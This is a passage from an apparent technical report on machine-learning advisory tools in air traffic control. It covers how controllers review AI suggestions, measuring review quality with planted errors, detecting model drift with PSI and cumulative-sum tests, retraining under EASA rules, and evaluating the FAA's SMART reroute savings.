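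Lower acceptance can therefore be a sign that an explanation is working. Westin and colleagues also make this point, and argue that explanations should help controllers judge whether a suggestion suits the situation. They also conclude that personalised advice is more acceptable, but their results support this less clearly. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimising model than with the model of their own style. The personal models were rough, because the researchers built them from patterns they saw in only six solutions per controller for each conflict.

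A French experiment found a more favourable reaction. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students at the aviation school in Toulouse. An algorithm proposed solutions to conflicts, alone or with a heatmap showing which other paths were safe or unsafe. The heatmap made participants more willing to use the tool and lowered the workload estimated from their brain activity. It did not change how much they thought the tool would help their performance. The researchers did not measure whether participants made better decisions.

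The gain in willingness only just reached statistical significance, and in the interviews experts ended up favouring the version without the heatmap. They feared that the extra colours would clutter the display and hide important information. Participants thought the heatmap would be more useful for training and planning, when people have time to study it. Some controllers, especially students, also began to doubt their own solutions when the algorithm proposed something else. Whether that doubt helps or harms depends on whether the algorithm is right.

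Neither study showed that explanations improved decisions. In the Toulouse study, explanations made people more willing to use the tool, and in MAHALO they may have helped controllers act on their own preferences. To test for an improvement, researchers would have to mix wrong suggestions with right ones and check whether explanations led people to accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones.

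An explanation can help a controller catch bad advice if it shows an input that they can compare with something they know. Suppose the heading tool recommends a turn on the assumption that the other aircraft will level off at 33,000 feet, but the controller has just cleared that aircraft to 35,000. Adding "predicted spacing 7 miles" to the display makes the bad suggestion look more convincing, whereas adding "assumes level-off at 33,000 feet" lets the controller see the mistake at once.

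### Why an acceptance rate proves little

If a tool makes 2,000 suggestions and 95% are right, 100 are wrong. A reviewer who accepts 95% of the suggestions at random accepts 1,900, as does a reviewer who rejects only the 100 wrong ones.

| | Accepts 95% at random | Rejects exactly the wrong 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Right suggestions accepted | 1,805 of 1,900 | 1,900 of 1,900 |
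| Wrong suggestions accepted | 95 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

A manager who looks only at the acceptance rate can't tell these two people apart. Of the suggestions that the random reviewer accepts, 5% are wrong, the same share as with no review. Removing this reviewer would let through five more wrong suggestions and 95 more good ones. Likewise, the 86% acceptance rate that Delta reported for Atlanta could result from careful review or from none.

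A better measure is the share of right suggestions accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. The random reviewer scores 95 − 95 = 0, and the perfect one scores 100 − 0 = 100. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything also scores 0.

The acceptance rate also depends on which options the designers give controllers. In MAHALO, controllers could accept a suggestion unchanged, alter the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its height instead. Only the Swedish version also let them reject the suggestion. If controllers accept 60% of suggestions unchanged, alter 35% and reject 5%, a supplier could report an acceptance rate of 60% or 95%. Alterations deserve a separate count, since a controller who keeps adding five degrees to the suggested turn gives the developers useful feedback.

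In live traffic, as in shadow running, a centre often can't tell whether a rejected suggestion was wrong. In a simulator, instructors can plant suggestions they know are wrong, such as a turn towards a third aircraft, and count how many the controllers accept. If there were 20 of these, the random reviewer would accept about 19 and the perfect reviewer would accept none.

Real controllers will fall somewhere in between, and measuring where takes a long time. If a controller catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. If instructors put those 20 errors among only 40 suggestions, the controller will soon become suspicious and catch more than in normal work. Keeping errors at 5% would take 400 suggestions, or 50 hours in a sector with eight conflicts an hour. If the tool is wrong only once in 1,000 times, no practical exercise can reproduce that rate, and simulator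 results will probably overstate the share of errors that controllers catch.

Bowden and colleagues avoided this problem by giving many participants a single failure each. A centre could do the same in its regular training. If each of 100 controllers meets one unannounced error in an otherwise normal session and half of them catch it, the centre knows its overall detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. It learns almost nothing about any individual, which may make controllers more willing to take part.

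The length and order of a session's phases matter too. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes a 24-minute simulation with eight minutes each of high automation, ordinary tools, and high automation that malfunctions. Controllers may need more than eight minutes of good advice to become complacent. If the faulty phase always comes last, tiredness and practice can also affect the result.

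### Keeping the skill to disagree

A controller who can no longer solve a conflict unaided has little basis for rejecting a tool's suggestion. According to Procter and Rouncefield, UK controllers must work at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation, the approval to control a particular sector. At eight conflicts an hour, that minimum would give a controller 112 conflicts a month to practise on. Following a tool's advice on 80% of them would leave about 22 to solve unaided, and only watching while software solves them all would leave none.

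The hours requirement would lose much of its meaning if watching the software counted as controlling, because a controller could remain fully validated without having solved a conflict for a year. Not counting it would keep validation tied to skill, but it would be more expensive because the centre would have to find 14 hours a month of hands-on work for every controller.

Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating controllers between roles, keeping them in hands-on control, and teaching them the software's methods and limits. Regular sessions without the tool would serve the same purpose. These should include detecting conflicts as well as solving them, since a controller may remember how to turn an aircraft but have lost the habit of searching for conflicts. In live traffic, the sessions are safest during quiet periods, but these give the least practice in dense traffic, where skill matters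 most, so some sessions have to take place in a simulator.

Trainees present a different problem because they have no earlier skill to preserve. Participants in Toulouse worried that relying on AI early in training could shape a novice's strategies too soon. It seems wise for trainees to learn a sector by hand before using the tool, although this lengthens training at centres already short of controllers.

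### Who answers for advice that proves wrong

The aviation professionals in EASA's survey named accountability among their main concerns about AI. When a controller follows a bad AI suggestion and two aircraft lose separation, a court, an employer and a safety investigator may disagree about who was responsible because their purposes differ. The court may have to decide who pays damages and the employer whether to discipline someone, while the investigator wants to know what to change.

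It is fair to hold controllers responsible for a mistaken instruction only if they had a real chance to catch the error. If the display showed that the tool assumed the other aircraft was cleared to 33,000 feet, the controller who had just cleared it to 35,000 could have noticed the mistake. If the suggestion relied on a faulty wind reading that was not on the screen, the controller had no such chance. Responsibility then lies mainly with the ANSP that put the tool into service, or with the developer if the tool did not meet its specification.

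Planted errors can also show managers which wrong suggestions controllers tend to miss. If controllers miss 70% of a certain kind in a centre's own exercises, its managers can expect similar misses in live operations. They can slow the traffic, improve the display or withdraw that type of advice. If they do none of these, they can't reasonably blame the next controller who misses such an error.

Blame also affects how controllers review advice. If managers punish controllers for accepting bad advice but never for refusing good advice, controllers protect their careers best by refusing whenever they are in doubt, and the tool falls out of use. But if managers question every refusal, controllers are safer accepting the advice.

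Several reviewers share responsibility for a reroute, and each may assume that another has done the checking. If four people approve a reroute and none checks the staffing of the sector it enters, their approvals provide no more protection against a staffing shortage than one would. The organisation can prevent this by assigning the weather, staffing and fuel checks to specific reviewers in advance and recording who made each check.

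## Detecting model drift in live operation

Controllers who have learned a tool's weak spots may not notice when the tool gets worse, because a drifting model still returns predictions in the usual format and at the usual speed.

### Three kinds of change

A model might predict, an hour ahead, when the Hamburg flight will land at Heathrow. Its inputs may change if airlines switch to larger aircraft, or if a winter brings more strong westerly winds than the training data contained. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this feature drift. Strong winds still affect flight times in the same way, so a model trained on enough windy days may stay accurate.

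In concept drift, the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes. Suppose Heathrow introduces an arrival procedure that adds three minutes for flights from the east. A flight from Hamburg with the same aircraft, wind and schedule as last month now lands three minutes later. A model trained on the old procedure will predict its landing time three minutes too early in any weather.

The data feed can also change while the traffic stays the same. Interference with satellite navigation can make an aircraft broadcast a position miles from where it is. A weather supplier might start sending wind speeds in metres per second instead of knots, so that the model treats a 20-knot wind as about 10 knots. Simple rules catch many of these faults. For example, a centre can reject a message that is an hour old, or a position that jumps 40 miles between two updates.

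An engineer has to know which kind of change has happened before responding to it. Retraining suits a new arrival procedure, but retraining on wind speeds in the wrong unit would produce a model that fails as soon as the supplier corrects the mistake.

Good design can prevent some of these problems. According to Belkoura, Maastricht required that its route predictor not depend on waypoint names, the design of military areas or agreements with neighbouring centres. The developers therefore converted flight plans into coordinates and mapped military areas onto a grid. Renaming a waypoint no longer affects the model, although moving the route still does.

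Developers can also test in advance how much accuracy a model loses when its data feed is poor. *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (2026) reports tests of AeroSense, a traffic predictor, on data with some aircraft deleted and errors added to others. As more aircraft were deleted, AeroSense lost accuracy much more slowly than comparable models. A control centre should also test a model with every aircraft in one region missing from the data, because satellite interference affects neighbouring aircraft together.

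### A monitoring pipeline for arrival times

Arrival times are among the easier predictions to monitor because the actual landing time is known within about an hour. The software logs each prediction with the model version and a copy of the inputs. For example, at 07:10 version 3.2 predicts that the Hamburg flight will land at 08:12. The flight lands at 08:15, so the error is +3 minutes. The log also needs to show whether controllers delayed the flight, since six minutes in a holding pattern would otherwise look like a model error.

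*Machine Learning Airport Surface Model*, by Coupe, Amblard and colleagues, describes a monitoring pipeline from a 2022 NASA field evaluation at two Dallas airports. A live monitor showed engineers the accuracy over the past few hours, which helped them find bugs. Another program calculated summary figures every night and stored them so that the team could track drift over several months.

The live monitor separated predictions by whether their inputs proved correct. In one example, the model that predicts departure runways at Dallas/Fort Worth had made 96 predictions. It was right 87.9% of the time for the 66 flights whose inputs were all correct, and 81.5% of the time for the 27 with at least one wrong input. With so few flights, that gap could be due to chance. The method is still useful because one model's output is often another's input. If the runway model's overall accuracy falls while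 its accuracy on correct inputs holds steady, the fault is probably in an earlier model or data feed.

*Combining Machine Learning Models to Improve Estimated Time of Arrival Predictions* describes a predictor that chains several models, including separate ones for delays caused by short turnarounds and by flow restrictions. A test on the final arrival time can't show which model has drifted. *TRACE* (2026) likewise criticizes drift detectors that monitor a single error rate, because they need a constant supply of true outcomes, can't detect drift until errors accumulate, and don't locate the source.

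Some checks can run before the outcome is known. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort these checks into three types and demonstrate them on a system that uses cameras to help aircraft land. The first type checks whether the operating conditions are those the developers expected, the second whether an input resembles the training data, and the third whether the model is behaving abnormally. An arrival predictor might fail the third check by giving a landing time that the aircraft could meet only by flying at twice its normal speed.

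The Dallas system used similar safeguards. It gave a default answer when an essential input was missing, and replaced runway predictions that were clearly impossible, such as one for southbound traffic when the airport was operating northbound. A sudden rise in defaults or replacements would show engineers that there was a problem before the accuracy figures did.

Once the outcomes are known, the centre compares errors by runway, weather and hour, because a serious local problem can have little effect on the overall average. Suppose 90% of arrivals use one runway, where the average error is two minutes. If the average error on the other runway rises from two minutes to six, the overall average rises only to 2.4. But groups can also be too small. Two runways, four kinds of weather and 24 hours make 192 groups, so an airport with 600 arrivals a day would average about three flights a day in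 each. It's better to compare runways, weather and hours separately first, and combine them only to investigate a problem.

The centre also needs a baseline for comparison, since a stormy week makes every predictor worse. NASA's team ran the older system alongside the learned model. At Dallas/Fort Worth, the learned model predicted 78.9% of landings to within two minutes, compared with 66.1% for the older system. Both systems' errors varied similarly over the summer, which suggests that difficult days affected both. If only the learned model had got worse, drift would have been a more likely explanation.

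High accuracy can also be misleading. At Dallas Love Field, the other airport in the evaluation, construction left only one runway in use for most of the period, so predicting the runway was trivial. A monitor there would have shown nearly perfect results, but these could not have been used to judge how the model would perform when the second runway reopened.

The last step is to decide what counts as a problem and who must act. EASA asks developers to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in preparation for monitoring in service. It doesn't give the values, and it leaves guidance specific to air traffic control for later. A centre could set two thresholds for its arrival predictor. An engineer would have to investigate within a day if the average error reached three minutes, and the supervisor on duty would stop using the predictions for the affected runway if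 it reached five. The supervisor needs the authority to do this without waiting for the engineer, who may be off duty.

### Comparing today's inputs with the training data

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a set of inputs has moved from the training data. The engineer divides an input into classes and compares each class's share in training, *p*, with its share now, *q*:

PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) ln(*q*/*p*)

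The table works this out for wind at an airport.

| Wind | Share in training | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Moderate | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Strong | 20% | 40% | 0.14 |
| **Total** | | | **0.24** |

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as a small change and one above 0.25 as a large one, so 0.24 is just short of a large change. These thresholds are conventions and don't show whether the predictions have got worse, which depends on how well the model handles strong winds.

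Another measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the table, light wind has fallen from 50% of the training data to 30% of current data, and light and moderate wind together have fallen from 80% to 60%. Both gaps are 20 percentage points, so the distance is 0.20. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (Tonguz, 2025) proposes this measure for AI-controlled road traffic signals.

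Drift alarms are hard to use with weather data because weather changes so often. *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network* (2026) found statistically significant shifts in weather inputs in nearly 85% of comparisons between periods, while the main operational and network inputs stayed stable in over 93%. An air traffic control centre would probably have the same trouble. An airport with 4,200 arrivals in a week also gets only about seven independent samples of the wind, one for each day. If 20% of days have strong wind and each day is independent, about one week in five will have no strong wind, and the PSI formula then gives infinity. Comparing a whole month with the same month in earlier years would reduce such alarms.

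Input checks are most valuable when the outcome comes late. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives the example of a forecast based on 60% of travellers having booked 30 days before arrival. If people start booking later and only 40% have booked by then, the forecast will be too low, but the final count would reveal this too late. Comparing booking times with those in the training data shows the change at once. A traffic manager who plans weeks ahead faces a similar delay.

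But PSI can't detect the new arrival procedure at Heathrow. The mix of winds, aircraft and departure airports is the same as before, so PSI stays near zero while flights from the east land three minutes later than predicted.

A more elaborate method has the same limit. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes monitoring how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. Unlike PSI alone, this can show that a change in the wind has altered the model's behaviour. But if neither the inputs nor the model has changed, those contributions haven't changed either, so someone has to look at the model's errors to detect a new procedure.

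### A running total of errors

A cumulative-sum test adds up small errors until they become too large to be chance. Each day, the engineer takes the average error *e*, subtracts a small allowance *k*, and adds the result to the previous total *S*. If the total falls below zero, it starts again from zero:

*S*(today) = max(0, *S*(yesterday) + *e* − *k*)

An alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a limit *h*.

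Suppose that from day 3, one in six arrivals at Heathrow uses the new procedure, which adds three minutes to each of those flights. This raises the average error for all arrivals by half a minute. The daily average normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of half a minute, so one day's average is not enough to detect the change. Engineers usually set *k* to half the change they want to detect, so *k* is 0.25 here, and *h* could be 2.

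| Day | Average error (minutes) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1.90 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 2.25 (alarm) |

Raising *h* reduces false alarms but slows detection. If daily errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a limit of 2 gives a false alarm about once every 336 days and detects the half-minute change after about eight days on average. A limit of 2.5 gives a false alarm about once every 930 days and delays detection by only two days. However, a centre that runs the test on 20 groups of flights would still get a false alarm every six or seven weeks at the higher limit, compared with every two or three weeks at the lower one.

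Bad weather that lasts several days makes the errors less independent and false alarms more frequent. Engineers can reduce this problem by testing the difference between the model's error and the error of a simpler predictor running alongside it.

The test above also misses some kinds of drift. It adds up only late landings, so the centre needs a second total for early ones. If flights from the east land three minutes late and an equal number from the west land three minutes early, the average error stays at zero, so the centre should also track the size of the errors regardless of direction. A separate test for arrivals from the east would probably have detected the effect of the new procedure within a day or two. Grouping by runway, weather and hour would not have isolated those flights. A centre knows about its own procedure changes in advance, so it can add a group for the affected flights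 before the change takes effect and use the general tests to detect changes it does not expect.

### When advice changes the outcome

The tests so far are unreliable when people act on a prediction, because the outcome no longer shows whether the prediction was right. If a flow manager responds to a forecast of 19 aircraft by holding five on the ground, the log records an error of five even if the forecast would otherwise have been exactly right.

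Retraining on that log can damage the model. If a sector can take 16 aircraft and, over ten such mornings, the flow manager holds five aircraft on eight of them and none on the other two, the log will show 14 aircraft on eight mornings and 19 on two. The average is (8 × 14 + 2 × 19) / 10 = 15. A model retrained on these records may predict 15 next time, a figure lowered by the earlier holds. Because 15 is below the limit, the flow manager holds none, and 19 arrive.

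To prevent this, the centre has to record every action people take because of a forecast. An engineer can then add the five held aircraft back to the 14 before retraining. The result is an estimate, because some of those flights might have been late anyway. Leaving out every morning when someone acted would be simpler, but those are the busiest mornings, so the new model would learn mainly from quiet ones.

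If controllers accept a heading tool's advice in 80% of conflicts, most of the new training data will contain the tool's own solutions. A retrained model may then match controllers' decisions more often simply because controllers have been following the old model's advice.

Coupe and colleagues explain that the Dallas system recommended an alternative route when its predicted take-off time was early enough compared with the predicted time on the filed route. Each flight takes only one route, so nobody can observe how a rerouted flight would have done on its original route, or how much time the reroute saved. Any claim about minutes saved by a tool like SMART has the same weakness.

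Choosing the reroutes with the largest predicted savings makes the savings look larger than they are. Suppose 1,000 alternative routes would save no time, and the error in the predicted saving has a standard deviation of six minutes. About 48 of them will seem to save ten minutes or more, and the software will recommend those.

An ANSP could measure the real saving by randomly withholding a small share of suggestions and comparing those flights with the rest. That seems acceptable for reroutes that only save time, since the flights would keep their filed routes. It would be wrong to withhold advice about an aircraft heading into a storm.

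Some predictions can't be checked against a true value, even when nobody intervenes. The Dallas models predicted how long an aircraft would take to reach the runway with no traffic in its way, but most aircraft meet some traffic. The team could only compare the learned predictions with the older system's and then check the resulting take-off times. The two systems differed by 1.48 minutes on average, and the team couldn't tell which was more accurate.

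### Drift measured in aviation

Most measurements of drift come from research on flight delays, not from systems in control centres. *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (2021) found that drift was frequent enough in its data that regularly retrained models outperformed models trained only once. It also found that accuracy alone is a poor measure. If 20% of flights are late, a model that predicts every flight will be on time is 80% accurate but misses every late flight.

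*Aeolus* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of testing models that predict late flights, using US data. It measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen late flight a higher risk than a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5. A simple neural network scored 0.645 when the researchers divided flights between training and testing at random, but only 0.600 when they tested it on flights that took place after those in its training data. That drop removes nearly a third of the network's advantage over guessing. Another model fell from 0.671 to 0.623.

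Not all of that drop is drift. The time-ordered scores come from flights between 1 and 15 June 2024, a period too short for airlines' schedules or fleets to change much. Splitting the data randomly also puts flights from the same stormy afternoon in both training and testing, which makes the test easier. The comparison is better evidence that random testing overstates a model's performance than that flight-delay models get worse within two weeks. An ANSP should ask whether a supplier split its test data randomly or by time.

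The collapse of air traffic in the pandemic changed many conditions at once, as sectors emptied, airlines parked aircraft, and flights met fewer queues. Xu and colleagues found that leaving the most abnormal of those months out of the training data raised AUC by 0.023 on average. Old data can therefore harm a model, even though more data usually helps. However, a model trained without those months has no examples of a sudden collapse, so the centre should treat another one as outside the model's operational domain.

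There seems to be no published measurement of how any airspace redesign, including Maastricht's in 2025, affected a live model's accuracy. Such a measurement would be very useful because a redesign has a known date, so engineers could compare the model's errors before and after it.

### What providers have published

ANSPs have published little about how they monitor live models. The main exception is Maastricht, which described its approach in a set of slides from 2021. The centre required automatic validation and monitoring so that operational staff wouldn't have to check predictions by hand. Belkoura charted how much the route model improved on filed flight plans for one flow of traffic during 2020. The centre also built a dashboard for a second model, which predicts whether a flight will skip a sector. The dashboard compares predicted sector counts with the actual ones. The slides don't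 specify warning thresholds or who must respond to a problem.

A more accurate route prediction sometimes produced a less accurate list of sectors, for example when the predicted line clipped the corner of a sector that the aircraft would in practice avoid. The flow manager needs the sector count, so a centre that monitored only the distance between predicted and actual routes could miss a decline in the accuracy of that count. Wrongly predicting that a flight will skip a sector makes the count too low, which Belkoura considers operationally worse than making it too high.

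EUROCONTROL's COAST service builds arrival-spacing models for individual airports. In slides from 2024, EUROCONTROL wrote that "retraining at each airport remains a constraint". Ten airports with their own models would need ten sets of baselines, thresholds and tests, but a bad retraining at one airport would not affect the other nine.

NASA's account of Dallas is more detailed than either of these, but NASA doesn't run air traffic control. Monitoring may well be better inside control centres than the public record suggests. An ANSP could settle the question by publishing its monthly error figures, any alarms, and how it responded to them.

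### Narrow, revert or retrain

When an alarm proves genuine, the quickest response is usually to limit the traffic the tool is used for. For the new arrival procedure, the centre could stop showing predictions for flights from the east and use the filed plan plus three minutes instead. Maastricht introduced its predictor for one flow of traffic in 2018 and added four more in December 2019, after controllers had validated them, so it could presumably withdraw the predictor from one flow easily and keep it for the others. Switching off the whole tool is a larger step and needs a fallback that people have practised.

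Reverting to an older version of the model helps if the latest version caused the problem, for instance through an error in retraining. If an airport procedure has changed, the older version will be just as wrong. To revert, the centre must have kept a complete copy of the older version. For each training run, NASA stored the date, the exact version of the code, the settings, the performance figures and the finished model, which lets engineers reproduce an earlier result.

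Sometimes a small correction is enough. The older system at Dallas/Fort Worth predicted landings 1.29 minutes too early on average, and an engineer could have corrected this by adding that amount to each prediction. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing between small and large corrections, tested on loan data. The rule calls for recalibration after moderate drift and retraining after severe drift, but only if the model's performance has also declined. With such a rule, a control centre would not have to retrain its model every time the wind changed.

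A centre can't retrain a model until the new conditions have produced enough data. If 60 flights a day use a new procedure and retraining requires 3,000 examples, this takes 50 days. Retraining also costs money, mainly for testing. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that the decision should weigh this cost against the cost of mistakes. If poor predictions cost airlines €5,000 a day in delay, and retraining and testing cost €200,000, retraining pays for itself after 40 days. It therefore makes sense for a permanent procedure but not for a two-week runway closure. A centre shouldn't use this calculation alone for a tool that affects separation.

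Choosing a model using only the latest data can make matters worse. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, studied how to choose between models using 16 years of US flight delays. The best predictor of delays changed with the seasons, so choosing by the latest month alone meant reacting to changes that didn't last. With 250 or more flights a month, giving every period equal weight worked best. In fifty years of US earnings data, where the best predictor changed once, permanently, the most recent period was the best guide if samples were large. Giving older periods steadily less weight was never the worst method in either case. A centre should therefore treat a lasting change, such as a new arrival procedure, differently from a temporary one, such as an unusual January, and the engineers need someone from operations to tell them which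 they are looking at.

Recalibration also changes the model's predictions, so it should go through the same change process as retraining, though with less evidence required. EASA's proposed AI rules would also stop a safety-related model from retraining itself while in service. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it deliberately prevents "adaptive or continuous learning" in such systems. Under those rules, a model that updated itself every night would not be acceptable, even if each update improved average performance.

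Frequent retraining is possible if the regulator approves a procedure for it in advance. The procedure could cover new versions that use the same inputs and the same type of model and pass a fixed set of tests, including tests on rare weather and on each runway. A version with a new input or a wider operational domain would need a new safety argument. The tests would also need updating, since a test set that predates a new arrival procedure would favour the old model over the retrained one.

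The centre should also require engineers to justify any change to its alarm thresholds. If they raise a threshold from three minutes to five because the alarm keeps sounding, they have changed part of the safety argument on which the tool went into service.

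## Late arrivals, traffic limits and safety margins

A tool can pass every drift test and still leave passengers as late as before, because airlines may change their timetables or add flights. Traffic managers can cut delay by wasting less time or by letting aircraft fly closer together, and most delay statistics don't show which they did.

### How a flight counts as late

The US Department of Transportation counts a flight as late if it reaches the gate 15 minutes or more after its scheduled time. It counts cancelled flights separately. An airline whose ten flights all arrive 14 minutes late has 140 minutes of delay and an on-time rate of 100%. If one of those flights arrives one minute later, the rate drops to 90%.

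Airlines report the causes of their own delays, dividing each late flight's minutes among five categories: the airline, extreme weather, security, the aircraft's late arrival from its previous flight, and the national aviation system, which includes air traffic control, heavy traffic and ordinary bad weather. Suppose traffic managers hold a jet for 30 minutes at seven in the morning, and it stays 30 minutes late on its next three flights. The airline would attribute 30 minutes to the aviation system and 90 to late aircraft. Anyone who judged a planning tool only by aviation-system delay would miss three-quarters of the delay it could have prevented.

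Europe also measures punctuality with a 15-minute threshold, but control centres are accountable mainly for air traffic flow management delay. This is the gap between the take-off time an airline requested in its flight plan and the later time that EUROCONTROL's Network Manager gave it, counted from the first minute. If the airline requests 07:00 for the Hamburg flight and gets 07:25, the flight has 25 minutes of this delay. It may still count as punctual, because slack in the timetable can let it reach its gate at Heathrow only eight minutes late. Ten minutes of circling over London would not add to its flow management delay.

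The control centre that asks for a flow restriction also states the reason, such as weather, staffing or capacity. If several restrictions affect one flight, the Network Manager assigns the whole delay to the one that causes the longest wait. Suppose a shortage of controllers would hold the Hamburg flight for 20 minutes and fog would hold it for 22. The Network Manager would then record 22 minutes of weather delay and none for staffing, although the flight would have waited 20 minutes even without the fog.

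Airlines can reduce late arrivals without making any flight faster, by padding their schedules. Suppose a flight's gate-to-gate time is normally distributed, with a mean of 85 minutes and a standard deviation of 15 minutes, and the flight counts as late if it arrives at least 15 minutes behind schedule. About 25% of flights will be late if the airline schedules 80 minutes, but only about 5% if it schedules 95.

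Padding a timetable helps passengers somewhat, because they can plan around a more reliable arrival time, but it hides delay from anyone who counts only late arrivals. Counting only late arrivals can also hide improvements. If a new tool saves five minutes a flight and the airline then cuts five minutes from its timetable, the share of late flights stays the same even though passengers arrive sooner. An overseer can avoid both problems by comparing gate-to-gate times with a fixed standard, such as times on the same route in an earlier year.

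### The comparison behind ten minutes saved

The FAA says SMART saves an average of about 10 minutes per reroute. That figure depends on what the agency thinks would have happened without the reroute. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Ryan and The Dallas Morning News' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* all report the figure, but none identifies the baseline the FAA used.

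The choice matters a lot. Suppose storms close a flight's usual route and SMART finds one that takes 165 minutes.

| Alternative | Time (minutes) | Apparent saving (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| The usual route in clear weather | 150 | −15 |
| The detour the older system would have chosen | 175 | 10 |
| The same detour after 20 minutes' wait at the gate | 195 | 30 |

The detour, with or without the wait, is a fair comparison if it is what would otherwise have happened. But someone has to judge that for each flight, preferably before knowing how the reroute turned out.

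Two of the government's examples show how confusing these figures can be. The Transportation Department told The Dallas Morning News that SMART had helped a cargo flight from Tampa to Dallas/Fort Worth arrive 12 minutes early. The FAA's example in Scripps News was a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. These may be different flights. If they are the same one, both figures could be right, since a flight that was heading for a 30-minute delay and arrives 12 minutes early has saved 42 minutes. The department didn't give the date or operator of the cargo flight, so outsiders can't check whether the two examples match.

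The cargo flight was due at Dallas/Fort Worth when more aircraft were arriving than the airport could handle. A quicker route may then only move an aircraft up the queue. If one aircraft lands every 90 seconds and the rerouted flight overtakes five others, it gains seven and a half minutes and each of the five loses one and a half, so no time is saved overall.

A reroute can also reduce delays for other flights, because it frees space for them. In a four-year trial of a rerouting system around Dallas and Houston, NASA reported that each rerouted flight saved a total of close to an hour of delay across all flights in the area. SMART's 10 minutes and NASA's hour therefore measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which tool is better.

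A typical single-aisle jet burns about 800 gallons of fuel an hour in cruise, so flying 10 minutes less should save about 130 gallons, but the FAA reports savings of nearly 80. Perhaps many of the flights were on smaller regional jets, or part of the saved time was on the ground, where engines burn less.

Alaska Airlines' claims for Flyways, the tool that SMART's developer sells to airlines, are harder to reconcile. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the airline credits the tool with saving tens of thousands of flying hours and about a million gallons of fuel a year. A single-aisle jet burns a million gallons in about 1,250 hours, so the two figures can't both be annual savings from reduced flying time, though the hours may be a total for several years.

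The rerouted flights were also a selected group. FAA reviewers had approved them and airlines had accepted them, and both would tend to choose reroutes that looked good. As with the Dallas route recommendations, choosing the largest predicted savings exaggerates the average. A few exceptional flights can also raise it. Rebecca Guy of the FAA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that one Atlanta reroute saved an hour, six times the average. The median saving would show whether most flights saved much less than 10 minutes.

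### A trial that could settle it

The FAA could test whether suggestions meant to save time actually do so by withholding some harmless ones at random. If flight times vary around their forecasts with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the trial would need about 63 flights with the suggestion and 63 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-minute saving. The total of 126 is fewer than the 180 flights that the FAA had rerouted when it took SMART nationwide. To have the same chance of detecting a five-minute saving, the trial would need about 500 flights in total.

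The analysts should compare all the flights that received a suggestion, including those whose managers or airlines refused it, with all the flights that didn't. Leaving out refusals would bring back the selection problem. If 86% of suggestions lead to a reroute and each reroute saves 10 minutes, the average saving per suggestion is 8.6 minutes.

A trial of individual flights can't show whether SMART reduces total delay, because rerouting one flight may increase or reduce delays to the flights it is compared with. To find out, the FAA would have to switch the tool's suggestions on and off for a whole region on randomly chosen days and add up the delay to every flight, which would take much longer. If bad-weather days in a region average 3,000 minutes of delay with a standard deviation of 1,200, detecting a 10% reduction would take about 250 days with the tool and 250 without. If the weather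 and the number of flights explain three-quarters of the variation, about 63 days of each would be enough.

Where random withholding isn't acceptable, analysts can match each rerouted flight with one that kept its route and had the same airports, aircraft type, hour and forecast weather. Matching is cheaper, and the FAA could do it with flights that have already landed. But a local manager may have refused a reroute because of something the records don't show, and that may also have affected the flight's delay.

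### More landings or wider gaps

SMART's minutes come from better routes, but a tool that predicts arrivals more precisely can also let aircraft land closer together. The number of landings an hour is

3,600 / (*m* + *zσ*)

Here *m* is the minimum gap between arrivals in seconds, *σ* is the standard deviation of the actual gaps around the target, and *z* sets how much margin the controller adds. If the gaps follow a bell curve, *z* = 1.645 leaves 5% of them below the minimum, and *z* = 2.576 leaves 0.5%.

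Suppose the minimum gap is 75 seconds, or 3 nautical miles at 144 knots. With a spread of 10 seconds, the target gap has to be 91.4 seconds to keep infringements at 5%, which gives 39.4 landings an hour. The table shows what happens if a better prediction cuts the spread to 6 seconds.

| Spread | Landings an hour with 5% infringements | Landings an hour with 0.5% infringements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 39.4 | 35.7 |
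| 6 seconds | 42.4 | 39.8 |

An airport that starts with 39.4 landings an hour and 5% infringements can use the better prediction to land three more aircraft an hour with the same share of infringements. Or it can land 39.8 an hour, slightly more than before, and cut the share of infringements to a tenth of its original level. It can also choose something in between, but it can't get both full gains at once.

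A few more landings an hour can greatly reduce delays for passengers. If 42 aircraft an hour arrive for three hours and the runway can handle only 35.7, the queue grows to 19 aircraft, and the last one waits about 32 minutes. At 39.8 landings an hour, the last aircraft waits about 10 minutes. Airlines and passengers therefore both have a reasonable case for using the gain to land more aircraft.

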